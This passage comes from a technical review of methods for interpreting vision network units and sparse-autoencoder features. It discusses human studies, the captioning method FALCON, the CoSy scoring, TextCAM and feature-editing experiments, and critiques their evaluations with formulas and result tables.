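Every score fell, as we would expect if people had partly learned where RISE puts heat, though HSIC could also be a worse key. The researchers say that the broad order holds, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.714 ($p = 0.111$). ViT-B remains first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP remain at the bottom. But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and CLIP and DINOv3 overtake ViT-S. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP do poorly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general are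 at a disadvantage.

The sparse autoencoder already gives each feature a value for every patch, so a map of those values could have served as a more independent answer key. This map would be the closest equivalent of a unit map, and scoring the clicks against it would directly test whether people knew where the feature fired.

As in the crowd study, participants always saw all three kinds of picture together, so the effect of each kind cannot be determined from the results. The optimised image might have helped people with features that have diffuse heatmaps, or led them to confident mistakes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* leaves optimised images out of its displays, on the grounds that they work less well than photographs and are especially hard to interpret for transformers. Its displays instead include the individual patches that activate a feature most,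 because some early-layer features respond to a single patch, which would be hard to identify from a whole photograph.

### Are these features easier to interpret than units?

The argument for sparse autoencoders is that a network may represent more patterns than it has units. Each unit would then have to take part in several patterns, so no single name would describe it correctly. Directions that combine many units might separate the patterns.

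The best evidence from people concerns a related technique. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ as

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $Z$ records how strongly each is present in each picture. The researchers chose this method over a sparse autoencoder because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which activations after a ReLU can never match because they are never negative. The researchers also consider this method more stable.

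For each of 80 units in ResNet-50, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, found ten directions in the activations of the unit's layer, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the two-choice task using reference photographs for either the unit or the direction. In a second experiment, the researchers chose low-value photographs from the same or similar ImageNet categories as the high-value ones, to make it harder to succeed by elimination. A third experiment used VGG16.

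| Experiment | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did better than units each time. Their scores were higher in deeper layers, while scores for units showed no clear trend. The advantage grew when elimination became harder, so elimination probably didn't cause it. But after looking at the trials, the researchers judged that their control was only partly successful.

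*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* defines an interpretable feature as one whose photographs share a recognisable pattern that people can also spot in new photographs. This is a reasonable test of whether a unit mixes unrelated things, but a more uniform set of photographs doesn't always make a feature easier to name correctly. Suppose a unit responds to wires and also to ladders, so its photographs show a mixture of fences, cages and building sites. A direction that separates out one part of this mixture might have nine photographs of cougars behind wires. People would easily match a tenth such photograph, but they would find it harder to tell whether the feature was the cougar or the wires than if they had seen the unit's more varied photographs.

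The same caution applies to a score proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which is high when a feature's most activating images resemble one another. A study with 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk found that the score matched people's judgements of similarity well. One of the top-scoring features fires on close-up pictures of koalas. A high score means the pictures are alike, but the feature could be responding to koalas, grey fur or round ears.

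Direct comparisons of sparse-autoencoder features with units also favour the features. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 students rated 640 displays per layer without knowing which showed features and which showed units. Both groups rated features as significantly more interpretable at every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where the researchers found features for things such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. But the confidence ratings for DINOv2 are a reason not to rely on such impressions.

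The pilot by Colin's group hints at a difference between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in an actual task. The average score was 0.556 for 80 DINOv2 "neurons" in the pilot, compared with 0.71 on clicks for DINOv2's sparse-autoencoder features in the main study. If both scores measure the same thing, people could barely locate what the units in the pilot responded to. However, the paper calls the 80 items "features" elsewhere, and the researchers may have chosen the two sets differently.

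*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* calls the overall evidence inconclusive, because some studies find these features clearer than units and others find them unstable. Colin's group measured the instability by training each autoencoder again from a different random start. Only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Keeping only the matched features changed each network's click score by at most 3.3 points, so the comparison between networks hardly depends on the random start. The name given to a particular feature might depend on it, because a feature that disappears on retraining may come from the autoencoder more than from the network.

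The number of directions also matters. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had labelled, using pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. They found that larger sets of directions can match the attributes less well and moderate sizes worked best. Colin and colleagues used ten directions per unit for every network. If the best number differs between networks, using the same number for all of them could account for some of the gap between ViT-B and the foundation models.

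## Adding words or controlled edits to the pictures

Viewers of photographs, heatmaps and optimised images have to name the feature themselves. Researchers have tried to help them by having a program describe the pictures in words, or by changing a single feature in a photograph and showing the edited version.

### From crops to captions

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, a method that describes a unit in a few words. They start with the ImageNet validation photographs on which the unit's value is above a high threshold. They make a Grad-CAM map of the unit for each photograph and crop the photograph to the hottest area. CLIP then compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and the researchers keep the five captions that match best. They take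 the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions and score each word $w$:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\max_p\, C^{w}_{q,p}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of crops, and $C^w_{q,p}$ is the similarity between crop $q$ and its caption $p$ if the caption contains the word, or zero otherwise.

The crops for one unit showed komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The top words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A word needs a score of only 0.08 to stay on the list. If a matching caption has a similarity of about 0.3, a word can reach that score by appearing for just over a quarter of the crops.

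Cropping a picture to the hot area of its heatmap keeps any ambiguity in the heatmap. If the hot area in the cougar photograph covers both fur and wires, the crop does too, and the best captions will probably mention a cougar, a cage or both. Captions also tend to name objects, so they are more likely to include "cougar" than "lines" even if the unit detects lines.

### Removing words with weakly activating images

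To remove words that fit the photographs but not the unit, FALCON uses a second set of photographs. These resemble the most activating ones but give the unit a low value. Write $h_i(x)$ for the unit's value on photograph $x$ and $h_{-i}(x)$ for the list of all the other units' values. A photograph qualifies if

$$h_i(x) < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad h_{-i}(x)\cdot \mu \ge 0.7,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the unit's average value and $\mu$ is the average of $h_{-i}$ over the most activating images. The researchers caption these photographs as well, and delete any word that appears for them from the unit's list. For the komondor unit, this removed "white" and "dog" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For another unit, the weakly activating photographs showed similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side". Kalibhat and colleagues concluded that the unit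 responds to the side view of an emergency vehicle.

This contrast could settle whether the unit in the cougar case responds to cougars or to wires. If it responds to wires, photographs of cougars in open country should produce low values, and the method would delete "cougar".

The search works only if the dataset contains photographs that show one possible feature without the other. If every corded coat in ImageNet belongs to a komondor, no photograph in it can show whether the unit detects the cords or the breed, so both words stay. For one pair of units, the search found no weakly activating images.

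The contrast can also remove words that describe what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to brown only on a green background, which is one possible reading of unit 1911. Brown animals on sand and grey animals among leaves could both activate it weakly, so the method would delete "brown" and "green", although the unit responds only when both are present. The method may have deleted "white" for the komondor unit in this way. The researchers also caption the weakly activating photographs without cropping them, so a word can be deleted because of something elsewhere in the scene.

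FALCON covers only a minority of units. Kalibhat's group required a unit's activation to exceed a very strict threshold, 16 standard deviations above the mean, on more than ten photographs. About 22% of units passed in SimCLR, a network trained without labels, but only 0.68% (about 14 of 2,048) passed in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. These shares depend on the threshold, so people might still be able to name the other units.

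Pairs of units were often easier to interpret than single units. One unit responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, but the photographs that strongly excited both showed only morels. Pairing can separate unrelated things that excite the same unit, but not a morel's colour from its texture.

### Approval from workers and scores on new images

Kalibhat's group asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge six words per unit, with three workers for each word. The group counted 84% of the words as relevant. However, a word counted as irrelevant only if at least two of its three workers rejected it (the threshold was 65%).

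In a second study, with 115 units, workers preferred FALCON's words to those of two older methods, MILAN and Network Dissection, in 86% of cases. The instructions favoured FALCON because workers had to pick words that fit the strongly activating photographs but not the weakly activating ones, and only FALCON uses that contrast to choose its words. As in the 2020 crowd study, workers could judge only the pictures, not the unit itself.

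Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, tested descriptions on new pictures instead. They gave each description to an image generator, made 50 pictures from it, and compared the unit's values on these pictures with its values on ordinary photographs. If $A_1$ contains the values for the generated pictures and $A_0$ those for the photographs, the main score is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b].$$

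The score is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture excites the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. A useless description should score about 0.5, and a perfect description should score 1. Kopf's group checked the score on output units, where the class name is the correct description. Across four networks, correct names averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49.

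The group then scored descriptions of 50 penultimate-layer units in ResNet-50. MILAN, which writes descriptions with a captioning network, averaged 0.44. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match whole photographs to words, averaged 0.95. INVERT averaged 0.96, but it has an advantage on this score because it chooses the label with the highest AUC.

In a separate test on ResNet-18, FALCON scored about 0.5, meaning its words predicted which pictures excite a unit no better than random words did. Workers in the earlier study had nevertheless approved of most of FALCON's words. The test was partly unfair because Kopf and colleagues switched off FALCON's filters to get enough units. With the filters on, only 27 units remained across three layers. On these, FALCON still did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on a second score, based on average values, but there were too few units to show by how much.

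A low score can also occur because the image generator draws the description poorly. Kopf et al. point out that MILAN often gives abstract descriptions, such as "white areas", which are hard to draw.

High scores can also mislead, because the comparison photographs are random. For a unit that responds to feathers, pictures generated from "bird", "wing" and "feathers" would all excite it more than photographs of cars or furniture, so all three names could score well. Generating pictures that each contain only one of the candidate attributes would be a better test.

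Descriptions may also fit only a unit's strongest responses. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that its descriptions fit quite well for the 0.1% of photographs that activated a unit most, but photographs from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things. Descriptions of colours fit this wider range better than descriptions of objects did, perhaps because the dataset had few photographs of each kind of object.

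Some descriptions are too general to be useful. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) counted more than 175 uses of "text" in MILAN's descriptions of 512 units in a CLIP network. That word may be accurate for many of the units, but readers can't use it to tell them apart.

### Words for a class heatmap

TextCAM, the 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, adds words to a class-level heatmap. For each channel $k$, it takes the pictures with the highest and lowest values and finds the direction $p_k$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets. It then adds up these directions, using the heatmap's own weights:

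$$T^c=\sum_k w^c_k\, r_k\, p_k.$$

From a prepared list, the method picks a few words whose CLIP vectors together come close to $T^c$.

The words recover some of the information that a heatmap loses by adding channels together. In the earlier example, weights of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for texture gave the same heatmap as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the colour channel's direction is $(1, 0)$, the texture channel's is $(0, 1)$, and both units have the value 1.5. Then $T^c$ is $(1.35, 0.15)$ in the first case and $(0.15, 1.35)$ in the second, so the two cases can get different words despite having the same heatmap.

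Zhao's group tested TextCAM on the shape and colour classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical. It chose the right word for all 100 pictures with each classifier. But the list had only six words, and the scenes combined colours and shapes evenly, so the pictures with the highest and lowest values for a colour channel would have differed consistently only in colour. In ordinary photographs, the pictures with the highest values for a wire channel might all contain cougars, and the channel's direction would then point partly towards cougars. Unlike FALCON, TextCAM doesn't look for similar pictures with low values, so it has no step for removing "cougar".

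In another test, Zhao's group trained networks on different kinds of picture and found that the words for sketches were mostly about shape, as one would expect. But sketches have little colour, so CLIP would rarely find a colour difference between the pictures that activate a channel most and least, whatever the channel detected. The ImageNet evidence consists of selected examples. In one, TextCAM described an egret as "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" and gave each word its own heatmap.

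### Editing one feature inside a photograph

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) try to separate features that fire in the same places by changing one of them and turning the result back into a picture.

They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 directions on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Write $h_p$ for the transformer's numbers at patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ for the value of feature $k$ there, and $w_k$ for the feature's direction. To edit the feature, the researchers multiply its value by $\gamma$ and add only the resulting change to the patch:

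$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 changes nothing. If the feature's value is 2, setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts $2w_k$ and removes the feature, while setting it to 4 adds $6w_k$. The researchers keep the original numbers because replacing them with the autoencoder's approximation would add errors from every other feature. They edit only the most active patches, choosing the fewest that cover 80% of the feature's total activity, but always at least four. The edited numbers then go through the rest of the transformer, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result into an image.

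In the main example, two features have almost identical heatmaps and most activating images, but the edits show that one feature controls whether a pattern is present and the other controls how dense it is. In another example, the photographs suggest that a feature responds to pale tail feathers, but it could also be responding to the tail's pose or prominence, or to birds in flight. Increasing the feature turns the tail whiter, which supports colour over the other explanations.

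An edit made with Gu's method shows what a feature's direction adds to the network's representation, whereas feature attacks and feature accentuation search for pixels that raise the feature's value. What the direction adds may not be exactly what makes the feature fire, because an autoencoder uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it back.

### Text, photographs and edits compared

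Gu and colleagues tested whether the edits help predict a feature's response to new photographs. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall, but the feature's value on one was at most 15% of its value on the other. The judge, an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose the photograph with the higher value, so guessing would be right half the time. No people took part in the test.

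The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Top" means the images that activate the feature most, and "low" means the images on which it has its lowest values. The text was a one-sentence description the same model had written from the top images. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

| Dataset and network | Text | Top | Top and edits | Top and low | Top, low and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
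| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

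Low images helped much more than edits. For birds and cars, adding low images to the top images raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, while edits raised it by 1.5. Low images are also much easier to produce, because they need neither an autoencoder nor a decoder.

Some of the benefit of low images could come from elimination, as in the two-choice tests with people. Elimination should be harder here because the photographs in each pair are so similar, but ruling it out would require a control with uninformative top images.

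On ImageNet, low images added only about two points. A likely reason is that a low image from ImageNet could show almost anything, while one from a bird dataset still shows a bird, so comparing it with a top image narrows down what the feature responds to. If so, low images chosen for their similarity to the top images, as in FALCON, might help more.

The edits gave a small but fairly consistent benefit. They improved on the top images alone in seven of the eight comparisons, and on the top and low images together in the same seven. If the answers were independent, a difference of up to about 1.8 points between two scores on 5,000 pairs could be due to chance. That margin may be narrower because each kind of evidence was tested on the same pairs, or wider because five pairs share each feature.

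Part of the gain from adding edits may come from heatmaps. The printed instructions mention a heatmap for every kind of picture evidence except the combination of top and low images. If the judge saw no heatmaps with that combination, adding edits to it also added heatmaps. How the active region is marked does matter. In a smaller test on NABirds with DINOv3, top images gave 70.6% with coloured overlays and 67.0% with outlines, a bigger difference than the edits usually made.

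Adding edited pictures to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4% on ImageNet with DINOv3. Gu's group say the right photograph is easier to identify on ImageNet because its categories are broader. That could explain a small gain, but hardly a loss of 3.3 points. The edited pictures probably misled the judge for some features, but the published results don't show why this happened with DINOv3 and not SigLIP 2.

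The researchers also left out features with more than 20% of their activity on the background. This excluded many spurious attributes, such as green backgrounds, so the results don't show how well edits would help someone discover that a classifier relies on them.

### What a sentence leaves out

A judge that sees pictures can match them by appearance without working out a name. Gu's group compared words and pictures more fairly, using 200 NABirds features from DINOv3. The judge either saw the pictures or read one sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra had written from them.

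| Evidence | Sentence | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top and edits | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and low | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Top, low and edits | 67.1 | 72.9 |

The sentence lost little when the evidence was limited, but 5.8 points with all three kinds of picture. Gu's group suggests that one concise sentence can't hold that much information. A longer description might do better.

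The sentence column matters more to someone who wants a name for a feature. Low images raised the sentence's score by 4.4 points, and edits raised it by 1.8. Adding edits to low images barely changed the sentence's score (67.3% and 67.1%), but raised the score for pictures by 3.5 points. The edits seem to have helped the judge match pictures more than they helped the model write a better sentence. This is tentative, because with only 1,000 pairs a difference of up to about four points could be chance. Results can also vary considerably between small tests: the score for top images alone was 7.2 points lower here than in the overlay test, which also used 200 NABirds features from DINOv3.

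The researchers also scored the sentences with CLIP, which gave all four kinds almost the same score, from 0.202 to 0.204. The scores didn't reflect the improvement from low images, perhaps because CLIP recognises general objects better than small differences between birds. This is a reason to be careful about using CLIP to write descriptions, as in FALCON, or to score them, as in the plausibility measure that Colin's group used.

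### When the edited picture misses its target

The decoder has learned to produce images from a network's representations, and it may add details that aren't part of the edit. If a feature for wires usually fires on photographs of cages, strengthening it might lead the decoder to draw a whole cage. A viewer would then have about as much trouble telling whether the feature responds to wires or cages as with the original photographs. Comparing pictures made with the feature weaker and stronger lets the viewer discount errors that the decoder makes in both, but not details that it adds only in response to the edit.

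Gu's group ran the edited pictures back through the network to test whether the edits survived decoding. The feature's value changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the other 35.6%, the picture did not show a clear increase or decrease in the feature, and a viewer would have no way of knowing this.

Edits worked better for features of the whole image, which are more closely connected to DINOv3's predictions. DINOv3 stores these features in a separate summary list that the decoder can't use, so the researchers found the patch features that most affect the chosen whole-image feature and edited those together. The intended change then survived in 87.0% of cases. In one example, a bird's neck gradually changed from brown to grey with black spots.

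They compared this with changing the patches directly along the gradient, which is closer to how a feature attack works. At one strength, the gradient method raised the feature's value inside the network by 342.5, but after decoding and re-encoding, the value was 18.5 lower than without the edit. The edit through 256 patch features raised the value by only 99.8 inside the network, but 33.9 of that increase remained after decoding and re-encoding. A large rise inside the network therefore does not guarantee that the picture contains the feature. Running each edited picture back through the network would be a simple way to discard failed edits before anyone interprets them.
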